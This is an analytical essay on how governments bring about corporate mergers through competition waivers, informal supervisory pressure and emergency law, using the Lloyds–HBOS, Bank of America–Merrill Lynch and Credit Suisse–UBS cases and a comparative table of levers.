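Competition law can still block a merger after a government has persuaded both boards to agree to it. Waiving the law removes that obstacle but doesn't give either company a reason to merge. In 2008 the British government let Lloyds TSB buy a struggling rival bank, HBOS, without a full competition inquiry. Lloyds had wanted such a deal for years but doubted the authorities would allow it.

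### Four kinds of waiver

In some countries a minister can overrule the competition authority. Britain's Enterprise Act 2002 lets ministers do this on a few public-interest grounds, and they used it to allow Lloyds and HBOS to merge.

A legislature can exempt a deal from competition law by statute. In 1966 the US Congress allowed the country's two professional football leagues to combine, provided the number of teams increased. A statute is the most secure kind of waiver because it binds the courts, but legislators may want something in return. Two leading supporters of the exemption came from Louisiana, and New Orleans got a team that November.

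A competition agency can choose not to sue over a merger. This is quick, but in the United States it doesn't bind state attorneys general, private plaintiffs or the agency's next leaders, all of whom can challenge the merger even after it closes.

Finally, a statute can give companies a defence in court for government-sponsored cooperation. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act does this in the United States, although it is designed for companies that stay separate.

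### What section 708 covers

Under section 708, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the president can bring companies together to make "voluntary agreements" when conditions may directly threaten national defence. The Federal Trade Commission gives the example of an agreement to make ships available to the military in an emergency. Without legal protection, competitors who met to divide up such work might be accused of collusion.

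The president can delegate the job to a senior official, who normally needs the attorney general's approval before consulting the companies. Officials chair the meetings and keep a full transcript. The official in charge must then certify that the agreement is necessary, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. An agreement lasts five years and can be renewed, but either official can end it at any time.

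A company that is sued must prove that the agreement covered what it did and that the government was actively supervising. Suppose several missile makers agree, under section 708, to share a scarce supply of rocket motors. They can discuss who needs the motors and when. If they also fix missile prices, which the agreement doesn't mention, they have no defence for doing so.

The missile makers keep their own shareholders, boards and profits during the agreement, and can compete normally again when it ends. A merger is meant to be permanent, so a permission that expires after five years, and that an official can withdraw overnight, is a poor basis for one. Section 708 doesn't mention mergers or let officials force a company to join an agreement.

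The Pentagon wants to use these agreements more. In *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026), the official Michael Cadenazzi says the agreements would let suppliers work together on supply problems, or "essentially collude".

AI companies have asked for a broader exemption from competition law so that they can coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's criticism is that the exemption would protect the companies from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, has also questioned the companies' sincerity, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports. Some senators tried to attach an exemption to defence legislation, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust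 exemption to defense bill*. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for safety cooperation than the debate suggests. The companies are asking to cooperate while remaining separate, so their request is not evidence that they want to merge.

### Why Lloyds wanted HBOS

Lloyds had planned since 1995 to grow by buying another company. The High Court judge's summary of his ruling in a later lawsuit, *Sharp and Others v Blank and Others* (2019), explains that foreign targets offered too few savings and British ones raised competition problems. In 2001 the government had blocked Lloyds's bid for the bank Abbey National. Lloyds had also approached HBOS over the years, and the two banks resumed preliminary talks in July 2008. Around then Lloyds's chairman, Victor Blank, mentioned the competition problem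 to Prime Minister Gordon Brown at a social event.

According to the High Court's full judgment in *Sharp & Other Claimants Listed in the GLO Register v Blank* (2019), Lloyds's head of strategy called the prospect of competition clearance "remote" in August and drafted advice against a merger, partly because both banks also needed more capital. In early September he wrote that the best hope was for regulators to consider the deal desirable on "national interest grounds". Lloyds was therefore thinking about something like a waiver before the government offered one.

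The American investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, and the money markets HBOS depended on almost closed. That evening Brown told Blank that the government would help if Lloyds wanted to buy HBOS, but that it would have to act quickly. Lloyds understood this to mean help with competition law. Three days later it offered 0.83 of its own shares for each HBOS share. The offer was about 60% above HBOS's market price but 30% below the book value of HBOS's assets after debts.

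*Mandelson approves Lloyds-TSB merger* (Robbins, 2008) described Lloyds as buying HBOS "at the Government's behest". The judge, who had heard the directors' evidence, concluded that the government "did not pressure Lloyds into making the offer". The judge's account is more convincing because Lloyds had long been looking for an acquisition. The waiver counts as permission, one of the four degrees of coercion.

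### Clearing the deal in six weeks

The merger of Lloyds and HBOS fell to the British authorities. Britain was then in the EU, but the European Commission leaves even a very large merger to national authorities if each company does more than two-thirds of its EU business in the same country. Normally the Office of Fair Trading would have investigated first and, if it had concerns, sent the case to the Competition Commission for a 24-week inquiry. Lloyds had made its offer conditional on avoiding that inquiry, and HBOS was unlikely to survive on its own for that long.

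On 18 September the business secretary, John Hutton, intervened to give ministers the final decision. Mondo Visione's *British government acts on HBOS Lloyds TSB merger proposals* reproduces his announcement, in which he said that the existing grounds for intervention covered only national security and the plurality of media ownership. He therefore invoked a new ground, the stability of the UK financial system. The Enterprise Act allowed him to do this before Parliament approved the new ground in October.

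The Office of Fair Trading's *Anticipated acquisition by Lloyds TSB plc of HBOS plc* (2008) found a "realistic prospect" of a substantial loss of competition in personal current accounts, mortgages, and banking for small businesses, especially in Scotland. A prospect can be realistic even if it is less than 50% likely, so a full inquiry might have cleared the merger.

The new bank would have 33% of current accounts in Great Britain. Concentration, measured by the sum of squared market shares, would rise by almost 500 points to 1,950. Under the office's guidance, a rise of more than 100 was a possible concern in any market with concentration above 1,000.

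The office was particularly worried because customers rarely switch banks. Suppose a bank can attract new customers by paying each of them £10 a year more in interest, but has to pay existing customers the extra £10 too. This costs £10 million a year for a bank with a million existing customers and £30 million for one with three million, so the larger bank has less reason to do it. HBOS had been winning more than its share of new accounts, and the merger would make it part of the market leader.

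The Office of Fair Trading thought the government could instead support HBOS until markets recovered, after which HBOS could become independent again or be sold to a buyer with no overlapping business. Lloyds did not offer to sell branches or make any other concession to reduce the harm to competition.

Peter Mandelson, who had replaced Hutton, had to accept the office's findings on competition and could decide only whether financial stability mattered more. On 31 October, after hearing from the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated the banks, he decided that it did and cleared the deal without a full inquiry.

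A government can use a waiver to get concessions from companies that already want to merge. Brown said that his government had insisted on assurances about mortgage lending, and the judge found that officials expected Lloyds to take on some of the risk in return for help with competition law.

### Had ministers already decided?

On 18 September, six weeks before the decision, Chancellor Alistair Darling said on the radio that "we will waive the competition requirements in relation to these two banks", although the decision wasn't legally his to make.

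Six people in Scotland challenged the clearance, arguing that such remarks had prevented Mandelson from deciding freely. A minister who has discretion under a statute must exercise it himself and with an open mind. In *Merger Action Group v Secretary of State* (2008), the Competition Appeal Tribunal accepted that the government had wanted the merger and had committed itself to changing the law to help it. But a civil servant gave undisputed evidence that Mandelson had taken advice, spoken to the head of the Office of Fair Trading and considered the options before deciding. The tribunal dismissed the case on 10 December, two days before HBOS's shareholders were due to vote.

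The tribunal could consider only whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was right. Mandelson could hardly have refused without embarrassing his colleagues and endangering HBOS, but the group needed evidence that he had actually closed his mind. Governments can apparently announce a waiver decision well before it is made, as long as the responsible minister then follows the proper process.

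### The pressure that came in October

In October the government began requiring banks to raise more capital. HBOS would have to raise £11.5 billion if the merger went ahead and £12 billion if Lloyds abandoned it. Lloyds would have to raise £5.5 billion with the merger and £7 billion without it, and its advisers did not think it could raise £7 billion from private investors.

Lloyds had been prepared to abandon the deal, but its board decided to continue at a lower price, eventually 0.605 of a Lloyds share for each HBOS share. At the Bank of England's request, the new terms also made it harder for Lloyds to withdraw.

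The High Court rejected the argument that Lloyds could have negotiated the £7 billion down. While the merger was still possible, the government would have kept to its figures "in order to make abandoning the merger unattractive". By this stage officials were pressing Lloyds to complete a merger it had freely chosen a month earlier. But the pressure came from the capital requirement and would have existed even if competition law had never been an obstacle.

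### The shareholders' lawsuit

About 5,800 shareholders, who together held less than 5% of Lloyds, later sued Blank and four other directors for about £385 million. They argued that no competent board could have recommended the deal, and complained that the directors had not told them about HBOS's emergency funding. The Bank of England had been secretly supporting HBOS since 1 October, and Lloyds had agreed to lend it up to £10 billion.

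The judge, Alastair Norris, ruled in November 2019 that the directors had not been negligent in recommending the merger. He agreed that they should have disclosed both sources of funding. But 96% of the votes cast had supported the deal, and about 1.4 billion votes would have had to change sides to defeat it. He found that disclosure would not have changed the result, and he dismissed the claims.

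The competition waiver did not protect the directors from their own shareholders. Their best defence was that they had weighed the deal's risks and benefits for themselves. A board that had merged simply because ministers wanted it to would find that much harder to argue.

### When a waiver becomes coercive

A waiver can put pressure on a company if the government offers it for one merger and refuses it for others. Suppose a failing bank's shares will be worth 20 if the state takes it over. One competitor would pay up to 60 for the bank and another up to 50, but neither can buy it without a waiver. If the government offers both a waiver, the first can win by paying slightly more than 50. If it offers one only to the second, the second can win by paying slightly more than 20. The government has then chosen the buyer and cost the failing bank's owners about 30 without ordering them to do anything.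 As with screening, this works only on a company that can't carry on alone.

A buyer that doesn't compete with the bank can also spoil the plan, because it doesn't need a waiver. If such a buyer would pay 40, the government's favourite must offer more. But if the buyer is foreign, the government may be able to block it through investment screening. Selective waivers are therefore more powerful when combined with screening, because the government can then exclude foreign buyers as well as domestic competitors.

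Darling's promise covered only "these two banks", so another large British bank that wanted HBOS would have had less certainty. But the new stability ground applied to other mergers too, and a rival could have asked for the same treatment. HBOS was in a weak position mainly because it was short of funding.

### Why foreign authorities can still object

A national waiver changes only that country's rules. Authorities elsewhere still apply their own laws to protect customers in their markets, and they can penalise a company that does business there.

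Lloyds and HBOS also had to notify Ireland's competition authority, which decided on 17 December, almost seven weeks after Mandelson. The Competition Authority's *Determination of Merger Notification M/08/036* (2008) considered the effect on competition in Ireland, not the stability of British banks. It cleared the deal because the two banks overlapped there only in lending against unpaid invoices, where their combined share was below 20%. When the foreign market is more important, a foreign authority can block the deal, as the European Commission did with the Korean shipbuilding merger.

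The British government could not waive the EU's rules on state aid either. It had told Lloyds that the bank would not have to sell a significant part of its business in return for public money. But in November 2009 the European Commission approved the aid on condition that Lloyds sold a retail bank with at least 600 branches.

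## Why do boards give way to informal pressure?

The officials who helped bring about bank mergers in Britain, the United States and Switzerland included the banks' own supervisors, who had many ways to make trouble for a board that refused. Lloyds had wanted to buy HBOS for years before ministers offered to help, but Bank of America was thinking of abandoning a merger in December 2008 when US officials, without issuing an order, persuaded it to go ahead. In March 2023 Swiss officials arranged UBS's purchase of Credit Suisse over a weekend.

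### Bank of America's second thoughts

Bank of America agreed to buy the investment bank Merrill Lynch on 15 September 2008, after a weekend of negotiations. Merrill was unlikely to survive another week alone. Shareholders approved the deal on 5 December, and it was due to close on 1 January.

*Bank of America* (Cuomo, 2009), a letter from New York's attorney general to Congress and federal regulators, describes what happened next. It includes sworn testimony from Ken Lewis, Bank of America's chief executive, and the minutes of two board meetings. On 14 December Lewis learned that Merrill's projected loss for the quarter had grown in six days from $9 billion to $12 billion. The loss eventually exceeded $15 billion.

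The merger agreement had a material adverse change clause, which lets a buyer withdraw if the target's business deteriorates badly enough before closing. Lewis thought the losses qualified, and *Come Under the TARP*, a law article on the episode, also argues that the bank had a strong case. Federal officials disagreed, and no court in Delaware, where both companies were incorporated, had ever released a buyer from a merger on these grounds.

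So refusing to close the deal was risky whether or not Bank of America won in court. If it won, it would avoid Merrill's losses, but Merrill might collapse and damage the markets that Bank of America depended on. If it lost, it would have to buy Merrill anyway, after months of uncertainty had weakened it.

### The telephone call

Lewis told Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson on 17 December that he was considering invoking the clause. That evening he met Paulson and Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, who asked him to wait. Lewis called Paulson again on Sunday 21 December and said the bank still wanted to get out of the merger.

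Lewis said Paulson replied that the government would remove the bank's board and management if the bank invoked the clause. Lewis could not remember whether the removal would come before or after the bank did so. The order matters because directors removed afterwards could still have cancelled the merger, while a board installed beforehand could have completed it. Lewis suggested that they "deescalate", and he admitted that the conversation changed his mind.

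The board met by telephone the next day. According to the minutes, Lewis passed on four messages from the Treasury and the Federal Reserve: cancelling the merger would endanger the financial system, the directors and managers would lose their jobs if they cancelled, the government would help with Merrill's losses, and the help would arrive by 20 January, after the merger closed. The board went along with Lewis without a formal vote.

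The minutes also state that the board "was not persuaded or influenced" by the threat of removal. This is weak evidence, since directors who admitted to sacrificing shareholders' money to keep their seats would have invited a lawsuit. Lewis testified that the threat mattered less than its seriousness, because an official would not say such a thing to the head of a bank in good standing unless the official really feared a disaster. But a threat that shows how strongly officials feel also shows how likely they are to act on it, so it is hard to separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the concern behind it. When an investigator asked whether he had felt he had a choice, Lewis said no, but he later conceded that he could have refused and resigned.

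### What Paulson and Bernanke said they meant

Paulson largely confirmed the conversation. He told the attorney general's office that, at Bernanke's request, he had said the government "either could or would" remove the board and management. In July 2009 he gave Congress a milder version, testifying that he had mentioned the Federal Reserve's powers to stress how destructive cancelling the deal would be, and that Bernanke had not asked him to threaten any particular action. Bernanke had testified in June that he neither made such a threat nor asked anyone else to make one.

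An email from the president of the Richmond Federal Reserve Bank suggests that Bernanke planned a narrower threat, that management would be removed if Bank of America cancelled the merger and then needed government help. Darrell Issa, the senior Republican at Paulson's hearing, summarised Paulson's threat the same way in the transcript printed in the House Oversight Committee's *Bank of America and Merrill Lynch* (2010).

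On this version, a bank that cancelled the merger and stayed healthy had nothing to fear. That would have been little comfort to Lewis, because his bank had already accepted $15 billion of public money that autumn, was about to report its first quarterly loss in 17 years, and could easily have needed more help if Merrill had failed.

### Did Lewis get what he wanted?

Edolphus Towns, the committee's chairman, first called the merger a shotgun wedding and later "a marriage of convenience". He asked whether Lewis had threatened to back out of the deal to get more money. Bernanke had suspected this at the time and called the threat a bargaining chip in an email.

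Lewis testified that he had not planned to use the clause to get a lower price from Merrill. But the minutes of 30 December record him saying that, without the officials' warnings, the bank would have invoked the clause and "would seek to renegotiate the transaction". He may therefore have wanted a cheaper merger more than a way out of it. If so, the officials took away his chance of a discount from Merrill's shareholders, and taxpayers provided some of the money instead.

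The government announced its support on 16 January 2009, two weeks after the merger closed. It bought another $20 billion of Bank of America's preferred shares and promised to share losses on about $118 billion of assets, most of them from Merrill. The two sides never signed a final agreement on the loss-sharing, and the bank paid $425 million that September to end the arrangement.

The directors had worried about giving up a contractual claim in return for an oral promise, so Lewis asked Bernanke to put the promise in writing. Paulson called back and said that a letter would be too watered down to be useful and would have to be made public. Lewis later testified that Paulson had told him not to disclose the talks. Paulson said he had been discussing only the Treasury's own disclosure duties. An email Lewis sent the board on 22 December doesn't fully support either account, because it describes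 public disclosure as something that "of course, we do not want".

Shareholders learned about the losses and the rescue only after the merger. In 2012 the bank agreed to pay $2.43 billion to settle a lawsuit over what it had failed to tell them. Shareholders had already voted Lewis out as chairman in April 2009, and he retired at the end of that year. In 2014 he settled with New York for $10 million and a three-year ban from running a public company. Giving way therefore hurt him too, but only months or years later, while Paulson's threat was immediate.

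Officials had threatened Lewis's job in December to make him complete the merger, but in January they did not remove him for what their own staff considered bad management. Federal Reserve staff believed that he should have noticed Merrill's problems by mid-November, and some senior officials wanted stricter conditions or new management. Representative Dennis Kucinich complained that the government had left Lewis in place, although Britain had replaced the managers of Royal Bank of Scotland and the US Treasury had pushed out GM's chief executive.

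### Credit Suisse's last weekend

Credit Suisse was in much worse shape than Bank of America. Its customers were withdrawing money rapidly in March 2023, and a 50 billion franc credit line from the Swiss central bank did not stop them. The Swiss government describes the bank as on the point of default (Bundesrat, 2024).

Officials reportedly told the banks that a merger was not optional. The officials had also prepared for a forced restructuring or a temporary state takeover in case no buyer agreed. Either would probably have left the shareholders with nothing, and an ordinary bankruptcy would have been no better for them. The board could bargain over terms, but it therefore had almost no reason to refuse a merger.

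UBS had more choice because it was healthy and could have let the state deal with its competitor. But a collapse would have hurt the whole Swiss banking industry, and UBS answered to the same regulator, the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA). It used its stronger position to ask for a low price and a lot of protection.

UBS reportedly first offered about 1 billion francs and eventually paid about 3 billion in its own shares. Credit Suisse's shareholders received one UBS share for every 22.48 of theirs. This valued each Credit Suisse share at 0.76 francs, compared with a market price of 1.86 two days earlier.

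Public help made the purchase safer. According to Nordmann (2025), a member of the parliamentary inquiry, the authorities made up to 250 billion francs of emergency loans available, of which Credit Suisse drew 168 billion, and guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. The guarantee covered a particular set of Credit Suisse assets. UBS would bear the first 5 billion francs of losses on them and the state would bear the next 9 billion, so losses of 8 billion would have cost taxpayers 3 billion. UBS gave up the guarantee that August without using it.

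The third kind of help came from bondholders. Credit Suisse had issued AT1 bonds, which pay high interest because the bank can cancel them in a serious crisis. On 19 March FINMA ordered the bank to write off all of them, about 16.5 billion francs (DLA Piper, 2025), so UBS took over a bank with that much less debt. Bondholders normally get paid before shareholders when a bank fails, but here the AT1 bondholders received nothing, while shareholders received the 3 billion francs UBS paid for the bank.

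### How the ordinance removed the vote

A Swiss merger normally needs two-thirds of the votes at a shareholder meeting. Organising one takes weeks, and Credit Suisse's shareholders might have rejected the price. So the government used its constitutional power to issue a temporary emergency ordinance. Lindemann Law's *Recent case law on the CS/UBS emergency merger* explains that the first version, on 16 March, dealt with liquidity loans and that the government amended it on 19 March. The amendments let the two banks merge without a vote by either bank's shareholders and added Article 5a, which authorised FINMA to order the write-off.

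The boards still signed the merger agreement. Officials could press two small groups of directors over a weekend, but not thousands of shareholders, so they changed the law instead. In the American case, the shareholders had already voted, so officials didn't need to change the law.

### The courts and the written-off bonds

About 3,000 bondholders filed more than 360 complaints against FINMA's order, and the Federal Administrative Court annulled it in October 2025. JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025) gives two main reasons: Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, so the event that allowed a write-off under the bond contracts had not occurred, and Article 5a was unconstitutional. Insurance Journal's *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling* (2025) quotes the judges as saying that such a serious interference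 with property required "a clear and formal legal basis". The court did not order repayment, and FINMA appealed to the Federal Supreme Court.

That appeal was still pending on 22 October 2026 (Bilanz, *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*, 2026), and no decision had appeared by early December. Bondholders have also tried other legal routes. By January 2026, Switzerland had received at least nine notices of dispute under investment treaties (IISD, *Switzerland faces ISDS claims over Credit Suisse AT1 bond write-off*, 2026). In July 2026, an appeals court in New York rejected bondholders' appeal in their case against Switzerland (Frank, *CS-Übernahme*, 2026).

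Shareholders have done worse. One man who had invested 149,900 francs in Credit Suisse received 533 UBS shares for his 12,000 Credit Suisse shares. He sued the state for 140,783 francs and lost, according to the Federal Supreme Court's press release *Klage gegen Eidgenossenschaft abgewiesen* (2025). In its written reasons, published in September 2026, the court accepted that the conditions for emergency law existed, though Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026) describes the judgment as qualified.

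An earlier claim came from a couple who had bought Credit Suisse shares between 10 and 15 March 2023. According to CDBF's legal commentary *State responsibility (Act I)*, they valued the bank at about 10 billion francs and so considered the price of 3 billion a gift of 7 billion to UBS. They lost in May 2025. Bilanz's *Wie das CS-Debakel juristisch bewertet wird* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether UBS paid too little, and raises the question of how to value a bank that may be about to close. The couple's 7 billion seems too high, because without the deal that weekend their shares would realistically have been worth almost nothing. But the price was also low because the government had left UBS with no competing buyer.

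In October 2026 the Supreme Court also upheld the government's cancellation of Credit Suisse managers' bonuses, overturning a ruling by the same lower court that had annulled the bond write-off. That makes a victory for FINMA in the bond case more plausible, though not certain, because the case depends partly on the wording of private contracts.

### Why the pressure works

A bank's supervisor has many powers, and a board that defies it on one matter has to worry about all of them. Bank of America needed the Federal Reserve's approval to buy Merrill, as the *Order Approving the Acquisition of a Savings Association* (2009) records. By 30 December officials were also discussing the bank's capital and a cut in its dividend. They warned the bank that if it declined public money now and asked for it later, the terms would be harsh.

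Suppose a supervisor has five ways to penalise a bank, and the directors see a 10% chance that it will use each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one penalty is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. But an angry supervisor might use several together, so the probability of any penalty could be lower but the loss larger. British officials had similar power over Lloyds when they set its capital requirements with and without the merger.

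A threat to remove directors can also work when regulators would struggle to carry it out. To remove a bank director formally, American regulators must generally show misconduct, a harmful result or improper gain, and either dishonesty or a continuing disregard for the bank's safety. The director can demand a hearing and then go to court. Regulators would have found it hard to prove all three against an entire board for using a clause in a contract. Paulson's threat, made by telephone, was enough even though he had no power to remove directors himself.

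A threat to remove directors is aimed at the people who decide whether to merge. Suppose a merger will cost shareholders $10 billion, and a director owns one share in every 100,000. The director's own loss is $100,000. If losing the seat would cost the director $1 million in fees and reputation, the director does better by giving way once the chance of being removed for refusing is above 10%. The shareholders, who might lose very little from a change of directors, would want the board to refuse. They could sue the directors for giving way, but that risk is a weaker deterrent because a lawsuit takes years and insurance often pays.

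Short deadlines also make resistance harder. Lewis had 11 days, including Christmas, between Paulson's threat and the closing date. The Swiss banks had until markets opened in Asia on Monday. Neither deadline gave a board enough time to find another partner or get a court ruling.

Finally, an oral threat leaves judges little to review. According to a headnote that a legal database added to the Bundesgericht's *Urteil vom 23. Mai 2025* (2025), steering rescue negotiations is not unlawful coercion without proof of a breached duty and of causation. The bondholders got further because they had a written order to challenge, but the Supreme Court still refused them access to FINMA's confidential discussions with UBS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026).

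American banking law protects similar secrets. The Federal Reserve invoked the bank examination privilege when New York investigated the Merrill deal, and the law generally bars banks from publishing what their supervisors tell them in confidence. A board under pressure may therefore be unable to appeal to its shareholders or the press.

### Companies without a supervisor

Lewis understood that the Federal Reserve could, in some circumstances, remove the board of a bank it regulated. No US official has that power over an ordinary manufacturer or software company. If Paulson had made the same call to such a company, its directors could have treated it as strong advice.

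An official who wants to punish such a company needs another power to do it. Cancelling a contract means following procurement rules, and an antitrust case needs a judge. These steps usually take longer than a weekend and create documents that the company can challenge. The company can also tell the public what happened. In *Vullo*, the New York regulator supervised the insurers but not the National Rifle Association, and it was the association that sued.

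No official is known to have tried Paulson's exact threat on an unsupervised company, so the comparison rests mainly on the difference in legal powers. Dependence on government money can also give officials the leverage that supervision does, as it did when Intel, which was waiting for federal grants, accepted the government as a shareholder. A merger would have been harder to obtain, because Intel's shareholders would normally have had a vote, and the Commerce Department has no power to cancel it.

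## How coercive has each lever proved?

Governments have tried all eight levers, but only some have led to a merger that a company would otherwise have avoided. The table leaves out Intel and Nvidia, which gave the US government shares or revenue instead of merging.

| Lever | Case | Partner named? | Cost of refusal | Route to court | Did anyone refuse? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | British railways, 1921 | Yes | Refusal impossible | Points of law only | Not once the Act had passed | Four groups |
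| Statute | Conrail, 1973 | Yes, a new company | Refusal impossible | Compensation only, after the transfer | Courts excused two railroads, at least at first | Assets transferred in 1976 |
| Ministerial order | FTIL and NSEL, 2014 | Yes | Refusal impossible | Full review | FTIL sued | Supreme Court struck down the order |
| Contracts | TAT and Western Air Express, 1930 | Yes | The central mail route | Only after the 1934 cancellation | No | Routes merged into TWA |
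| Contracts | US defence suppliers, 1993 | No | Fewer orders | No order to challenge | General Dynamics shrank instead | Many mergers, some already under way |
| Credit | Chrysler, 2009 | Fiat or another viable partner | Closure | Bankruptcy court | Some lenders | Alliance, then full merger by 2014 |
| Credit | LG Semicon, 1998 | Yes | The LG group's credit | No order to challenge | LG, for 12 days | Sold to Hyundai |
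| Credit | Samsung and Daewoo, 1998 | Yes | Bank loans | No order to challenge | Talks stalled | Swap collapsed |
| Licence | Nigerian banks, 2004 | No | Public deposits, perhaps the licence | After losing the licence | 14 banks failed | 89 banks became 25 |
| Licence | Nigerian banks, 2024 | No | A smaller licence | Courts approve mergers | Most raised money instead | Few mergers |
| Licence | Malaysian banks, 1999 | Yes, then no | The central bank's goodwill | No known challenge | Owners protested | Ten groups |
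| Licences, stations and patents | American Marconi, 1919 | Yes | Its main stations | No known challenge | Held out for months | Sold to RCA |
| Screening | Banco BPM, 2025 | Reportedly | Little | Regional court | Its shareholders and rivals upset the plan | No merger by December 2026 |
| Screening | Qualcomm, 2018 | No | None | Procedure only | No merger sought | Stayed independent |
| Screening | US Steel, 2025 | No | Nippon's higher price | Procedure only | Did not sell to Cleveland-Cliffs | Sold to Nippon |
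| Shareholding and loans | Korean Air and Asiana, 2020 | Yes | Asiana's survival | Failed challenge to share issue | No | Merged in 2024 |
| Shareholding | Daewoo Shipbuilding and Hyundai, 2019 | Yes | None, as both sides agreed | EU courts | European Commission | Blocked in 2022 |
| Shareholding | Renault and Nissan, 2019 | Yes | Little | No order to challenge | Nissan | No merger |
| Waiver | Lloyds and HBOS, 2008 | Yes | None for Lloyds at first | Failed challenge | No | Merged |
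| Informal pressure | Bank of America and Merrill, 2008 | Yes | Board seats and future help | No order to challenge | Wavered for days | Merged |
| Informal pressure and emergency law | Credit Suisse and UBS, 2023 | Yes | Everything, for Credit Suisse | Bond case on appeal | No | Merged |

### Ranking the levers

*Industrial Restructuring* (Roe and Carlsson, 1984) classifies restructuring in six developed countries by its level (a company, a sector or the whole economy) and by whether its motive was defensive or positive. Neither classification predicts how much choice a board has. The Chrysler rescue and the Lloyds waiver were both defensive, but Chrysler would have closed if it had refused, while Lloyds could have declined.

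Statutes are typically the hardest lever for companies to refuse, followed by rescue loans, operating licences, pressure from a supervisor and government contracts. Shareholdings, screening and waivers are typically the easiest.

Statutes and ministerial orders rank in the top degree of coercion, "order", because the companies' consent has no legal effect. Under the *Railways Act 1921*, the merged British companies could be made to repay, with interest, the costs of the tribunal that settled their terms. India's ministerial order was just as coercive on paper but failed in court, so the most coercive lever isn't always the most effective.

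A rescue loan counts as a threat when nobody else will lend to the company. Operating licences also count as threats, but slightly weaker ones, because a bank can often escape by raising capital. Export licences have been closer to an inducement, since Nvidia could have given up its Chinese sales and survived. Informal pressure is a threat when it comes from the company's own supervisor.

Government contracts are harder to classify, because they are a threat to a specialised supplier but an inducement to a company with plenty of other customers. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Walter Folger Brown* reports that many of the 44 small airlines operating in 1929 depended entirely on mail contracts, and describes the 1930 law as allowing Brown to make them "merge or die". Western Air Express had more choice because it had two profitable mail lines. Defence suppliers were somewhere in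 between. Don Fuqua, who ran their trade association, said the Pentagon had signalled in 1993 that "we had better effect mergers", according to Government Executive's *The End of Merger Mania* (1998).

The Pentagon's payments for restructuring were only an inducement, and perhaps a small one. Hughes Aircraft bought General Dynamics' missile division before the payments began, and officials rejected its request to be reimbursed for $112 million of the resulting costs, according to Brookings' *Merger Mania*. This is only one deal, but it suggests that falling orders mattered more than the payments.

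Screening and waivers only let a government decide whether a willing buyer may proceed. A minority shareholding also serves mostly to permit a merger, while control of both companies is almost as effective as the power to order one.

### Does dependence matter more than the lever?

The same lever can affect companies very differently. South Korea's banks overcame LG's resistance in 12 days, but Samsung, which had much less debt relative to its equity, let its swap with Daewoo collapse.

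*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) reports a similar pattern in smaller decisions. Israeli managers whose companies sold a larger share of their output to the government said they would give up more profit to invest in an area it wanted to develop. American defence contractors that depended more on the government replied more positively to women asking about jobs, at a time when the law required contractors to improve their hiring. These are correlations, and answering a job enquiry is a much smaller concession than giving up independence. But they suggest that dependence affects how companies respond even when officials haven't made a specific threat.

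The Florida East Coast Railway is the worst fit for this claim. It went into receivership in August 1931 and later needed a reorganisation plan approved by the Interstate Commerce Commission. The commission twice chose to merge it into the larger Atlantic Coast Line. The St. Joe Paper Company, which held most of the railway's main bond issue, objected, and in 1954 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission had no power to propose a merger that the railways had not worked out themselves (Frankfurter, *St. Joe Paper Co. v. Atlantic Coast Line Railroad*).

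This railway could wait because it was still running trains and its cash position had improved, even though 23 years in receivership and bankruptcy made it look highly dependent. The commission also lacked the legal power to force a merger. Congress had considered compulsory railway mergers several times since 1920 and always declined to authorise them, even in the late 1930s, when railways with 31% of the country's mileage were bankrupt or in receivership. Dependence therefore makes a company vulnerable only if officials have a lawful, or at least uncontested, way to exploit it. A company can also be too deep in debt to threaten, as Daewoo was.

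The target's dependence on the government matters more than the type of lever, and governments can create that dependence as well as exploit it where it already exists. *Equity as Tribute* (Gans 2026) models companies that sell small, passive stakes to the government that regulates them. In the model, a government with bargaining power gets the shares for nothing if its policy can hurt the company badly enough. If the government can first increase the company's exposure to that policy, it does so just enough to push the price down to the legal minimum. The model is about share sales, not mergers, but Nigeria's central bank did something similar when it raised the minimum capital requirement above what most banks held.

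### Does it help to leave the partner unnamed?

Malaysia provides the best evidence that it does, because its central bank tried both approaches on the same banks, although it relaxed the deadline at the same time.

A target's shares usually jump when a buyer makes an offer. Miang Hua Lee's 2002 thesis, *Shareholder Gains During the Bank Merger Announcements in Malaysia*, measured how the shares of the lead banks and their targets moved around the announcements of July 1999 and February 2000, after allowing for the wider market. It found no statistically significant gains or losses and attributed this to the central bank having arranged the mergers. That fits the complaint that a bank with an assigned buyer could not expect a good price. But few banks were listed and markets were still recovering from a financial crisis, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

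The British railways are the main exception. Parliament named the companies in every group, yet they mostly argued about details. But they also had a tribunal that could set the price if they failed to agree. Naming the partner probably causes less resistance when the owners trust someone else to set the price.

Leaving the partner unnamed also doesn't help a company that, like Chrysler, has only one possible partner.

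### Can a veto do more than steer?

Banco BPM, Qualcomm and US Steel all avoided merging with the domestic company that their government preferred or that stood to gain from its veto. GE's 2014 takeover of the French engineering company Alstom is a less clear example. GE wanted to absorb most of Alstom's energy business, but the French government intervened and, according to *State Created Barriers* (2016), "re-engineered" the deal instead of stopping it. The companies put parts of the business into joint ventures.

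The government made two companies accept a form of partnership they had not originally chosen. But they still wanted a deal, and could have escaped the conditions only by giving it up. A veto can therefore force changes, sometimes large ones, to a deal that both companies want, but it can't create a willing buyer or make a healthy target sell.

### Shareholdings and waivers on their own

Most successful cases involved more than one lever. The Korea Development Bank had money to offer as well as votes, and Lloyds faced a new capital requirement after ministers had promised it a waiver.

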